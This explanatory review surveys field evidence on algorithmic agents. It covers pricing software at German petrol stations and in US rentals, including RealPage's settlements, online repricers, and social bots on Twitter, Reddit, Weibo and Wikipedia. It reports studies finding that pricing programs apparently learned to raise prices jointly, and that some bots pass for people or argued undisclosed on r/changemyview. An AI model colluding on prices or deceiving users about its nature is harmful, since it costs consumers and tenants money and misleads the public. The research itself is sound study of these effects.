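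However, Hu and Murphy (2020) found in *Vestigial Tails?* that the NYSE's closing auction worked better without floor traders. Both exchanges hold a closing auction at the end of each day to set the official price. Most traders at the NYSE had to submit their orders by 3:50 pm, but floor brokers could enter or cancel theirs until ten seconds before 4:00, and their orders stayed out of the published auction information until 3:55. When the floor closed, the volume that the exchange showed as matched at 3:55 rose from 56% to 84% of the final total, and the gap between the price it indicated at 3:55 and the final price shrank by about 31%. Both changes disappeared completely when the floor reopened on 26 May, which is hard to attribute to the pandemic.

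This seems to conflict with a 2020 draft of the floor study, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*. In it, Brogaard and colleagues reported that the damage was greatest around the opening and closing auctions. But they measured spreads, volatility and pricing errors in the half hours containing the auctions, while Hu and Murphy measured the auction's own prices and published information. Floor brokers could have helped the clients whose orders they handled and still left everyone else uncertain about the closing price.

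Hu and Murphy suggest another link between the two results. Some firms with floor traders are also designated market makers, which must post narrow spreads throughout the day. These firms' privileges in the closing auction may partly subsidize that work. If so, investors who trade at the close have been helping to pay for cheaper trading during the rest of the day.

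## Field data on pricing software: fuel, rents and online retail

Shops, landlords and petrol stations rarely reveal whether software sets their prices. In *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) give this as a main reason nobody had linked pricing software to higher prices in a real market. Researchers must first work out which sellers use the software, and their results depend partly on how accurately they do so. They must then explain any rise in prices, because software can weaken competition but can also help each seller price better on its own.

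### Finding the software at German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which shares the prices with apps and navigation systems. The policy was meant to help drivers find cheap fuel, but it also lets pricing software track every rival's prices. According to trade publications, such software became widely available in Germany in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price reports to measure the software's effects.

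No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in ways that software would explain. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, describe the final method in a short article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The method tracks four markers: how often a station changes its price each day, how fast it responds to rivals, and how strongly it reacts to changes in the oil price and in the local weather. The researchers use a statistical test to find the week with the sharpest break in each marker. They count a station as an adopter if its sharpest breaks in at least two markers fall within four weeks of each other.

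Suppose a station goes from four price changes a day to nine in early June 2017, and two weeks later its usual response time to a rival falls from three hours to 20 minutes. That station counts as an adopter, but it would not if its response time had fallen in October instead.

About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, which is reassuring, because random changes would have been spread over the whole period. The method can still miss a station that bought the software but barely changed its pricing, or include one that just got a more energetic manager. Errors like these usually make an effect look smaller than it is. A shift in local competition would be a more serious problem if it changed how often stations adjust their prices, because the method would then tend to pick out stations whose margins were about to change anyway.

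Because stations choose whether to adopt the software, the researchers used head-office support for it, such as subsidies or training, as an instrumental variable. That support is not public, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy. This would mislead them if a brand had also changed its pricing policy at about the same time. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) repeated the analysis with the quality of local broadband, which the software needs, as the instrument and got similar but somewhat larger estimates.

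### When every station in a market adopts

Adopting pricing software raised a fuel station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15% on average. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. This suggests that better demand prediction alone doesn't explain the higher margins, since it should have helped those stations too.

In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. The size of that increase changed as the study developed:

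| Version | Average rise in margins | Rise where every station adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | 9% | 28% (two stations) |
| January 2021 draft | about 9% | about 38% (two stations) |
| Final version, as summarised by Clark and Ershov | about 15% | almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The 28% figure comes from the abstract of the working paper by Assad and colleagues, and people still quote it as the published result. The method changed between versions. The 2021 draft used three markers and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. In that draft, the 38% increase amounted to 3.2 cents a litre, and pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

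Once every station in a market had adopted pricing software, each was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Matching cuts quickly makes undercutting less profitable, as the theory of collusion requires. In the 2021 draft, the more expensive of two stations also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

Margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude, as Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers did. But those sellers would have needed decades to learn this if they had changed prices only as often as the stations did. Commercial software may learn faster because it starts with historical data. Alternatively, station owners may have needed a year to notice that cutting prices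 no longer won them customers.

When only one of two stations adopted the software, margins didn't change, so a trial that gave it to one station per town would have found no effect. This seems to conflict with Brown and MacKay's finding that a single fast seller can raise prices. The adopter's speed advantage may have been too small to matter, because German stations without the software could also see every rival's price in real time and respond the same day.

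The study can't show whether stations in the same market used the same program. This matters because a shared supplier could coordinate its customers' prices, while separate programs would have to learn to coordinate. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software.

### Rents that fell faster and rose faster

For US apartments, researchers know which pricing program each landlord used. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that uses data from many landlords to recommend a rent for each type of apartment. Property managers can reject the recommendations, so the software is not fully autonomous, but they reportedly accept 80% to 90% of them.

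Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, worked out who had adopted pricing software from conference surveys, press releases and social media. They combined this with yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for about 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used such software, as did all 20 of the largest management companies. Most adopters used either RealPage's YieldStar or LRO, a rival program that RealPage bought in December 2017.

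Calder-Wang and Kim consider two things the software might do. It might help each landlord react faster to changes in demand, or it might choose the rents that maximise its users' combined profit. Compared with similar buildings without the software, users should then see:

| What the software does | In a recession | In a recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts faster to demand | Lower rents, fewer vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies |
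| Maximises combined profit | Higher rents, more vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies |

During the recession, from 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged less than similar buildings in the same metropolitan area and had fewer vacancies. During the recovery, from 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more vacancies. The recession results are good evidence that the software reacted faster to market conditions, which benefited tenants in those buildings at the time. Faster reactions alone could also explain the recovery results, so those results don't show whether the software also maximised its users' combined profit.

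Comparing neighbourhoods provides better evidence of whether the software does more than help landlords react faster. If that were its only effect, rents and occupancy would have moved in the same direction. Instead, the more buildings in a census tract used the same program, the higher its users' rents and the lower their occupancy. The share of nearby buildings using the other program made no clear difference. However, the pattern could also appear if running a building had become more expensive in the neighbourhoods where one program was common.

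### Do users price as one landlord?

To deal with this problem, Calder-Wang and Kim used a conduct test, which compares how well two models of firms' price-setting fit the data. In one model each landlord maximises its own profit, and in the other landlords who use the same program maximise their combined profit.

The models differ in how they treat tenants who leave after a rent increase. A landlord acting alone loses whatever profit those tenants would have brought in. If some of them move to another building that uses the same program, the group keeps part of that profit, so the group's best rent is higher. If all buildings are alike, the most profitable markup over cost is:

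markup = (rent ÷ e) ÷ (1 − D)

Here e is the percentage of tenants a building loses when it raises the rent by 1%, and D is the share of those tenants who move to another building that uses the same pricing program. A landlord acting alone behaves as if D were zero.

In the ten cities where Calder-Wang and Kim ran the test, the average rent was $1,431 and the typical value of e was 3.26, which gives a markup of $439 for a landlord acting alone. They estimate that only 21% of tenants who leave a building move to another one in their data. If about a quarter of those choose a building with the same program, D is about 5% and the markup rises by $23 to $462. This rough calculation shows why joint pricing might raise rents only slightly even when many landlords take part.

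Nobody outside the companies knows what each apartment costs to run, so the test infers the cost by subtracting each model's markup from the actual rent. It then compares these implied costs with something that affects markups but shouldn't affect costs, such as how many similar buildings are nearby. If a model implies that costs are higher wherever there are few competitors, its cost estimates probably include some markup that comes from market power.

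For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured joint pricing among YieldStar users (test statistic 2.93) and among LRO users (2.67). A statistic above 1.96 is unlikely to be due to chance. It found no clear evidence of joint pricing between the two groups. After RealPage bought LRO, the result for full joint pricing among all its customers was inconclusive. That makes sense if, as RealPage has stated, it kept running the two programs separately.

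The difference in markup between the two models averaged $25 a month per apartment in 2019, up from about $14 in 2009, when far fewer buildings used the software. For the estimated 4.2 million apartments using it nationwide, that is $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives $1.5 billion, which doesn't match its monthly figure. In slides for a February 2026 conference, Calder-Wang and Kim highlight a larger figure of $53 a month, but this assumes joint pricing across both programs, which the test did not establish.

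All these figures depend on e, which measures how readily tenants move when rents rise. In the 2024 version of the study, its typical value was 4.79, not 3.26. Using 4.79 in the rough calculation above would reduce the extra markup from $23 to $16. The White House Council of Economic Advisers used the 2024 values in *The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing in Rental Housing* (2024), so its estimate does not independently confirm the study's.

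### Better information, or too small to matter?

Landlords who share data might charge more without coordinating. Suppose a landlord sees only the enquiries about its own building and can't tell whether a busy week is due to chance or a rising market, so it always charges $1,500. With data from other buildings, it charges $1,600 when demand is strong and $1,400 when demand is weak. If other landlords do the same, their rents move together and are higher when demand is strong, although each is only maximising its own profit.

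Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose a way to separate this effect from collusion. They ask whether some assumption about what landlords knew, combined with a plausible cost, would make an observed rent the best choice for a landlord acting alone. If so, better information may explain the rent. Otherwise, the rent needs another explanation, such as landlords' fear that rivals would punish a cut. The January 2026 abstract describes the method but gives no estimate of how much of the rent increase is due to collusion, so better information remains a possible explanation.

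A different objection is that the effect is small. *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, by Doane, Froeb and colleagues, puts it at about 1.5% of rent, compared with the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels. That estimate comes from the 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's own study. The newer figure of $25 is about 1.7% of the average rent of $1,431. Because the two figures are so close, the disagreement is mostly about how to interpret the effect.

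Doane and colleagues argue that apartment buildings are usually too full for landlords to profit from coordinating. Average US occupancy was 94.3% in February 2026. If nearby buildings have few vacancies, they can't take many tenants from a landlord that raises its rent, so the landlord has less to gain from an agreement with them. In the underlying model, from *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, sharing occupancy data makes landlords compete harder, because each can cut its rent when rivals have empty apartments. Doane and colleagues add that better forecasts give landlords less reason to keep apartments empty in the hope of a higher-paying tenant.

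These arguments predict lower rents and higher occupancy where landlords share more data. Calder-Wang and Kim found higher rents and lower occupancy in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program, though differences in costs could explain that. The amount is not trivial either, since a landlord with 1,000 apartments would gain $300,000 a year from an extra $25 a month on each, and would only have to accept the software's recommendations to get it. Froeb and Tschantz, two of the article's four authors, have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

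### Fast and slow sellers online

Some online retailers change their prices several times an hour and others about once a week. Brown and MacKay's 2023 paper *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* shows how this difference alone can raise prices. Under the paper's model, when the greeting-card sellers from the earlier examples both choose their prices once a week at the same time, each charges $5 and takes $250.

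Now suppose that seller B can respond to A within seconds and always picks its most profitable reply, which is $3 plus 0.4 times A's price. If A raises its price to $6, B no longer stays at $5 but moves to $5.40. A then takes $259 instead of the $240 it would have taken if B had stayed put, so the increase pays. A's best price turns out to be $6.18:

| When B can respond to A | A's price | B's price | A's takings | B's takings |
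|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the next weekly change | $5.00 | $5.00 | $250 | $250 |
| Halfway through the week | $5.53 | $5.21 | $257 | $272 |
| Within seconds | $6.18 | $5.47 | $259 | $299 |

Both prices are higher than before, although neither seller threatens the other and B always undercuts A. B, the faster seller, gains more. A has little reason to catch up, because if both were equally fast and chose their best replies, the price would return to $5 and A would earn less.

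The model fits what Brown and MacKay observed in online medicine prices, where retailers with slower technology charged about 30% more for the same products. In the example, the slow seller charges 13% more. But speed may not be the main cause of the 30% gap. A retailer that competes on low prices has more reason to buy fast software, and a retailer whose customers value its service can charge more and review its prices less often.

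Many smaller sellers on online marketplaces use repricers that follow simple rules. Suppose two sellers offer the same phone case, which costs each of them $10, and each repricer undercuts the other by 10 cents. The price soon falls close to $10. One seller then sets its repricer to return to $15 every night, when few people are shopping. Because the other repricer's rule is to stay 10 cents below its rival, it raises its own price to $14.90, and the decline starts again.

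In a 2022 study of Amazon sellers, Leon Musolff found price cycles in which some repricers regularly raised their prices, often at night, to get rivals to follow. Calder-Wang and Kim cite the study as evidence that repricers, which usually can't learn, can still raise prices. A researcher who looked only at daytime prices might see constant undercutting and conclude that competition was fierce.

In *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Hanspach, Sapi and Wieting studied Bol.com, a large marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. They found that automated sellers could either raise or lower the price of the most prominently displayed offer. These results are less alarming than those from the German fuel market, which is unsurprising because marketplace sellers use many different pricing rules and joining a marketplace is much easier than building a petrol station.

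### The RealPage settlements and state laws

The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that it had reduced competition among landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 requires the company to stop using competitors' non-public information when its software generates rents, and to remove features that limit rent decreases. According to Doane and colleagues, RealPage may use only data that are at least 12 months old. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, and no court found that it had broken the law. A group of states argues that the settlement doesn't end their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

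Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, describes a $359,925,000 fund for renters. It also states that the companies deny wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who is right. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported in November, citing a 15 October filing, that the court had approved the settlements.

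New York went further and banned landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". On 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked that provision. The judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects, but said the decision was a close call (Devlin, 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws*). New York has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

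California's AB 325 applies to more than housing and prohibits using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law, and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site.

### What prices can't show about intent

Suppose two landlords raise their rents by 3% in the same week. They may have seen the same growth in demand, accepted recommendations from the same program, or agreed on the increase over the phone. The rent increases would be identical in all three cases, but the law treats them differently.

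Similar pricing is not illegal in itself. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) explains that courts look for "plus factors", such as conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same. Knowingly choosing a less accurate pricing program because competitors use it might be an example. To prove this, a court would need evidence beyond the firm's prices, showing what the firm knew and why it chose the program.

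Statements by the people involved are also useful but limited evidence. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) quotes a RealPage executive who said, when asked about the software's role in a 14.5% rent increase in Nashville, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." The remark is evidence of what the executive believed, or wanted customers to believe, but it doesn't show how much rents would have risen without the software or that landlords had agreed to raise them.

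High rents can also result from a statistical mistake. Calder-Wang and Kim note that software may underestimate how many tenants a rent increase drives away, because rents and demand often rise together. In the earlier calculation, a landlord acting alone should add $439 to its costs when e is 3.26. If the software estimated e at 3 instead, it would add $477. The extra $38 a month would be more than the $25 that Calder-Wang and Kim attribute to joint pricing.

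A pricing program's code could help distinguish a mistake from a plan. Clark and Ershov point out that when people collude, their pricing rules exist only in their heads, whereas a program's rules are in its code. They suggest that authorities run pricing programs in simulated markets to see whether the programs punish price cuts. Calder-Wang and Kim propose that results like theirs could help justify an investigation in which authorities demand access to the code. Investigators could also obtain contracts and messages, which are more likely than the code to show whether landlords knew the software was setting rents for their joint benefit.

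## Field data from social platforms and Wikipedia

Social bots are harder for researchers to identify than sellers using pricing software were for economists, because many operators design their bots to pass for people. Estimates of the number of bots and their effects on everyone else therefore depend on the tools used to find them. Wikipedia is the main exception, since its rules require operators to identify their bots.

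### Why bot counts disagree

Much of the research on Twitter bots relied on Botometer, a free service run by Indiana University. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, describes how it worked. Botometer collected an account's recent activity and connections and calculated about a thousand features, such as when the account posted and how emotional its language was. A model trained on accounts that people had already labelled then used these features to give the account a score from 0 (like a person) to 1 (like a bot). Researchers chose a cut-off and counted every account above it as a bot.

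When bots are rare, even a fairly accurate detector overcounts them. Suppose 50 accounts in 1,000 are bots, and a detector catches 80% of bots but also flags 10% of people. It flags 40 bots and 95 people, so about 70% of the flagged accounts belong to people. A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would report that 13.5% of the accounts are bots, when the true figure is 5%. If there were no bots, the researcher would still report 10%.

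A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the count:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (13.5 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 5%. But the estimate is sensitive to the false positive rate. If the detector wrongly flags 12% of people instead of 10%, the same count implies that only 2.2% of accounts are bots.

Botometer's error rates varied widely between groups. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, report that in April 2018 it scored 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter above the usual cut-off of 0.5. A year later the figure was 0.4%, possibly because the developers had added those accounts to the training data as examples of human accounts. In May 2019 it still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa, and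 missed 61% of the automated accounts in a public directory of bots.

*Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) cites an independent test in which an early version of Botometer caught more than 90% of the bots in most of the collections tested, though it did worse on types it hadn't seen before. A detector that recognises known families of spam bots can still misclassify a busy politician as a bot.

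The choice of cut-off adds to the disagreement. Published studies have used values from 0.25 to 0.76, according to *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), and some have gone higher:

| Accounts | Cut-off | Counted as bots |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties, 2017 | 0.76 | 9.9% |
| Followers of German parties, 2019 | 0.76 | 51.8% |
| Followers of German parties, 2019 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Indian accounts that repeated misinformation | 0.90 | 0.8% |

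The first row comes from a study that Gallwitz and Kreil tried to replicate, and the next two from their replication. The last is from *Duplicating Deceit* (2025), which used a strict cut-off to avoid flagging people as bots. The measured number of bots following German parties rose fivefold in 20 months, while the parties lost followers. A change in Botometer is a more likely explanation than a real increase in bots.

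Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that the method is circular, because the best cut-off depends on how common bots are, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) repeats the often-quoted estimate that 9% to 15% of Twitter users were bots in 2017. The 15% figure came from an early version of Botometer, without manual checks, and later versions assumed it when calculating the probability that an account was automated. Larger datasets don't necessarily solve the problem. TwiBot-22 contains a million users, but its creators produced the labels partly by combining the outputs of seven existing classifiers, so a new detector can score well by reproducing those outputs.

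Gallwitz and Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that Botometer had flagged, including 109 followers of German parties, and found no social bots. They were looking for automated accounts that pretend to be people to manipulate opinion, a narrower category than automated accounts in general. A very convincing bot might also have passed their inspection. Their result is strong evidence that many published counts of social bots were far too high, but it doesn't show that Twitter had none.

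Many of the accounts that detectors correctly identify as bots don't hide that they are automated. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) looked at accounts that had tweeted about COVID-19 at least ten times. Among the 1% with the highest bot scores, 17.8% had a name containing a word such as "bot", "paper" or "preprint", which is typical of accounts that openly share new research. A bot count that includes such accounts is a poor measure of deception.

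Outsiders have had even less data since mid-2023, when Twitter, now called X, restricted access and Botometer stopped scoring accounts. Botometer returned in September 2024, but only with scores from before the shutdown.

Botometer's logs also show which accounts people suspected of being bots. Elmas analysed 1.18 million checks that members of the public ran between 2020 and 2023. The typical checked account was almost four years old, twice the age of the typical active account, and had four times as many followers. Only 4.4% were less than a month old. Accounts that many people checked tended to have higher bot scores, and Twitter was more likely to suspend them. But most checked accounts were established ones that only one person ever checked. Elmas cites earlier work showing that people increasingly call political opponents bots to discredit them, so the possibility of bots can affect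 even people who never encounter one.

### Did bots spread false news on Twitter?

The best-known evidence that social bots spread low-credibility content comes from the 2016 US presidential election. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, collected 13.6 million tweets that linked to articles from 120 unreliable websites. They took a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared such links and gave each a Botometer score. The 6% that scored above 0.5 had posted 31% of the tweets linking to the articles.

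Shao and colleagues identified two ways likely bots might have helped an article spread. Likely bots were most common among the accounts sharing an article in the first few seconds after it appeared. They also tended to mention users with many followers, who might then pass the link on. People retweeted likely bots almost as often as they retweeted one another. In a network of 227,363 accounts, removing the small percentage with the highest bot scores eliminated nearly all the retweets of these articles.

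Each of these findings has another possible explanation. Six per cent of 915 is about 55 accounts, so misclassifying a few very active ones could change the 31% considerably. Shao and colleagues did check that Botometer wasn't just giving higher scores to more active accounts. A website's own account may automatically tweet each new article, which would put automated accounts among the first to share it without any plan to manipulate readers. The removal exercise assumes that people who retweeted a link from a bot would not have seen it elsewhere.

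In *The spread of true and false news online*, published the same year, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral concluded that people caused false news to spread faster than true news. They traced about 126,000 retweet chains from 2006 to 2017 of claims that fact-checkers had investigated. False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after allowing for differences between the people who posted them, and true claims took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Those who spread false claims had fewer followers on average, so audience size can't explain the gap. Vosoughi and colleagues ruled out bots as the cause because bots sped up true and false claims by the same amount.

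The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because one is about the amount of sharing and the other about the difference between true and false news. In this made-up example, bots post 31% of everything:

| | True story | False story |
|---|---|---|
| Shares by people | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Shares by bots | 450 | 765 |
| Total | 1,450 | 2,465 |

The false story gets 70% more shares than the true one. Removing the bots would make both stories less visible but would not change that percentage.

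Shao and colleagues found that sharing by likely bots went along with disproportionate sharing by people for articles from unreliable sites, but not for articles from fact-checkers. This suggests that bots did more to spread the unreliable articles. These findings differ somewhat from those of Vosoughi and colleagues. In a preprint, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) pointed to two differences in method that might explain the disagreement. Vosoughi and colleagues studied only fact-checked claims, and they did not consider bots that reshare links first posted by people.

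González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, studied how much attention bots attracted during the 2017 independence referendum in Catalonia and the yellow vest protests in France. Verified accounts, which mostly belonged to news organisations and public figures, were much more visible than bots. But bots attracted more attention than ordinary people's accounts did, so ordinary users could still have lost attention to them.

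Later work hasn't settled the dispute. *Measuring user engagement with low credibility media sources* notes that findings depend heavily on the case, and cites studies that found many bots but little effect on the conversation. In the COVID-19 data, accounts that challenged the scientific consensus had about the same bot scores as those that supported it, and coordinated accounts scored no higher than others. Research on X still uses Botometer's old scores, and *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026) calls the tool "well-validated" despite the criticism. All of these studies measure what people shared or saw, so they don't show whether anyone changed their mind or vote.

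### Bots that announce themselves on Reddit

Researchers can avoid the detection problem by running the accounts themselves. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) created one Reddit account that appeared to belong to a person and another that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The accounts gave $1 awards to relatively inexperienced users, with a message praising the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explaining that the post had won a lottery. The researchers randomly assigned 2,442 users to nine groups, one of which received nothing.

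None of the awards made people post more over the next 12 hours. Recipients were more likely to send a thank-you message to the account that appeared human than to the bot. Those who won the bot's lottery posted less and wrote fewer words than the group without awards. These differences may be due to chance, because Oda and colleagues compared many groups without correcting the p-values. The lower of the two p-values, 0.009, would not be significant after a simple correction for eight kinds of award, which lowers the usual threshold to 0.006.

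The contrast with the undisclosed bots on r/changemyview suggests that disclosure may matter, but those bots also wrote tailored arguments, while these sent one line of praise.

*The Effect of Bots on Human Interaction*, by Safadi, Lalor and Berente, distinguishes two types of long-standing Reddit bots. Reflexive bots respond automatically to something in a post, for example by replying to a Wikipedia link with a summary of the page. Supervisory bots enforce a forum's rules, such as by deleting posts that break them.

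The journal version of the study, published in *MIS Quarterly* in 2024, covers almost 70 million posts. It measures three features of conversations between people. In direct reciprocity, Ann replies to Ben and Ben replies to Ann. In generalised reciprocity, Ann replies to Ben and Ben replies to someone else. Preferential attachment is the tendency for new replies to go to people who already receive many.

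More activity by reflexive bots was associated with less direct and more generalised reciprocity. According to Terry College of Business' *More chatter and less connection*, people interacted with a wider variety of others but more often exchanged single posts than held a conversation. If Ann used to reply to two people, who both replied to her, and now replies to four people, only one of whom replies to her, her contacts have doubled while her two-way exchanges have halved. A platform that counts posts or connections would record this change as an improvement.

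Supervisory bots were associated with less preferential attachment, the tendency of well-connected members to attract still more connections. In forums with few of these bots, a few prominent members work out the norms and get others to follow them. Once software deletes posts that break the rules, those members have less to do and become less central. Whether that is a loss depends on how they used their position, because a forum can suffer when a moderator is overworked or too controlling.

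An earlier conference version reported that reflexive bots increased the depth of discussion, which seems to contradict the finding of fewer exchanges. Both can be true, because a long chain of replies may consist of ten people who each post once.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here. Moderators tend to add bots when a forum grows, and in a larger forum two strangers are less likely to meet again, so growth could produce some of the same pattern without any bots. The data also end in 2019, when bots mostly followed fixed rules. A bot based on a language model can hold a conversation, and might either draw people into a discussion or replace one of them.

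### Weibo's comment bot

Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, runs a bot called CommentRobot that uses a language model to write public comments under people's posts. Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov (2025) studied its effects in *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, using about 106,000 posts by 64,000 users from January 2024 and focusing on each user's first contact with the bot.

Posts that received a comment from an AI-powered bot got 23% more comments and 11% more likes, according to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025). Much of the extra discussion was between people rather than with the bot. Relevant bot comments with social cues increased engagement most.

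The bot might have picked posts that were going to do well anyway. To address this, Gao and colleagues used instrumental variables and ran an experiment with 348 active Weibo users, in which a post received no comment, a comment from a person or a comment from the bot. Gies College of Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users ‘socialize’, but do they work?* (2025) reports that both kinds of comment led to more engagement than no comment, with no significant difference between them.

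People who received a bot comment wrote more posts involving the bot but did not post more overall, which implies they wrote fewer posts of other kinds. Weibo had aimed the bot at less active users, apparently hoping to encourage them, but active users benefited more.

The gain per post doesn't measure the gain across all of Weibo, because the bot may draw comments away from other posts. Suppose readers have time to write only 1,000 comments across 100 posts. The bot comments on half the posts, and readers shift towards them. If those posts now receive 11 comments each and the others receive 9, a researcher comparing the two groups would find a difference of 22%, close to the one on Weibo, although readers wrote no more comments in total. The authors whose posts the bot ignored would be worse off. The real effect probably lies between this extreme, in which all the extra comments come from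 other posts, and one in which they are all new.

Platforms may have little reason to look closely at automated accounts. Milena Tsvetkova, a computational social scientist at the London School of Economics, points out in the European Research Council's *Bots, amplification and system-wide effects* (2025) that these accounts inflate the activity figures companies report to investors.

### Wikipedia's declared bots

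On Wikipedia, a bot normally has its own labelled account, and editors must approve its task before it runs. Its edits stay in the public record, so researchers can see what it did without using a bot detector. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) reports that bots make up to 16.5% of edits to the English edition. Most fix links, correct errors or do other routine work. In some languages bots also write many of the articles, including more than half of those in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions.

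Anti-vandalism bots provide the clearest evidence of a benefit. ClueBot NG scans new edits to English Wikipedia and undoes those that look like vandalism. In the first half of 2011 it broke down four times, for days or weeks at a time, which gave researchers a natural experiment. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) found that undoing bad edits took almost twice as long while the bot was down. People eventually removed the damage themselves, so the bot mainly contributed speed. It shortens the time that readers are exposed to vandalism and saves volunteers the work of removing it.

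Some of this may have harmed newcomers. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) tried to explain why the number of active editors on the English Wikipedia had been falling since 2007. They had people judge the early edits of a sample of newcomers. The share editing in good faith had stayed fairly steady, but those newcomers had become less likely to stay and more likely to have their first contributions rejected, which predicted leaving.

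Bots were only part of the cause. Many rejections came from people using semi-automatic tools, which show an editor one suspicious edit after another and let them undo each with a click. Wikipedia's written rules had also become harder for newcomers to change. The study compared newcomers who had been rejected with others who hadn't, so it can't completely rule out that the rejected ones were less committed or less skilled to begin with. ClueBot NG's breakdowns are better evidence of cause and effect, but they were too short to show whether newcomers stay longer without it.

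Both findings describe what happens when a tool works faster than any person. It can remove a malicious edit before anyone reads it, but it can also reject a beginner's clumsy edit before anyone has explained what was wrong. Consistent with this, research summarised by Reeves and Simperl found that Wikipedia's editors generally accept bots but react more strongly to those that police people's behaviour than to those that do tedious work.

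### Do Wikipedia's bots fight?

Bots also undo one another's edits. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) examined the first ten years of Wikipedia in 13 languages. On the English edition, the average bot undid other bots' edits 105 times over the decade, while the average person undid other people's edits about three times. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. The paper concluded that simple, useful bots could get into conflicts lasting years because nobody had designed them to deal with one another.

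Later the same year, Geiger and Halfaker reanalysed these cases in *Operationalizing conflict and cooperation between automated software agents in Wikipedia*. They read the edit histories and the bots' task descriptions, and concluded that most of the supposed conflicts were routine maintenance.

Redirects show how the confusion arises. Suppose the page "Car" redirects to "Automobile", and editors then rename that article "Motor car". One bot updates the redirect to the new name. A year later the editors change the name back, and a second bot restores the old redirect. The redirect page is now identical to an earlier version, so a researcher looking for undone edits would record the second bot as reversing the first, even though both bots correctly followed the editors' name changes.

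Geiger and Halfaker found some real conflicts, but these were a small fraction of the total. Their reading of the record is more convincing because they considered what each bot was for. It is consistent with the general warning that separately designed programs can interfere with one another, but it shows that a count of reversals is a poor measure of how often that happens, even on a site where every bot is labelled and every edit is public.

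### AI-written posts in 2026

Language models have created a new measurement problem, because a person can publish text that a program wrote. Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, released a browser extension in April 2026 that checks posts as people scroll past them. Its first report covers 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words, according to PPC Land. These are the shares that it classified as fully AI-generated, as given in The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*:

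| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Pangram says its detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 human-written texts. False positives undermined many Botometer studies, but if that rate is right, they would account for fewer than 100 of the roughly 138,000 posts Pangram's detector flagged. The detector probably misses some AI text, which would make the true shares higher.

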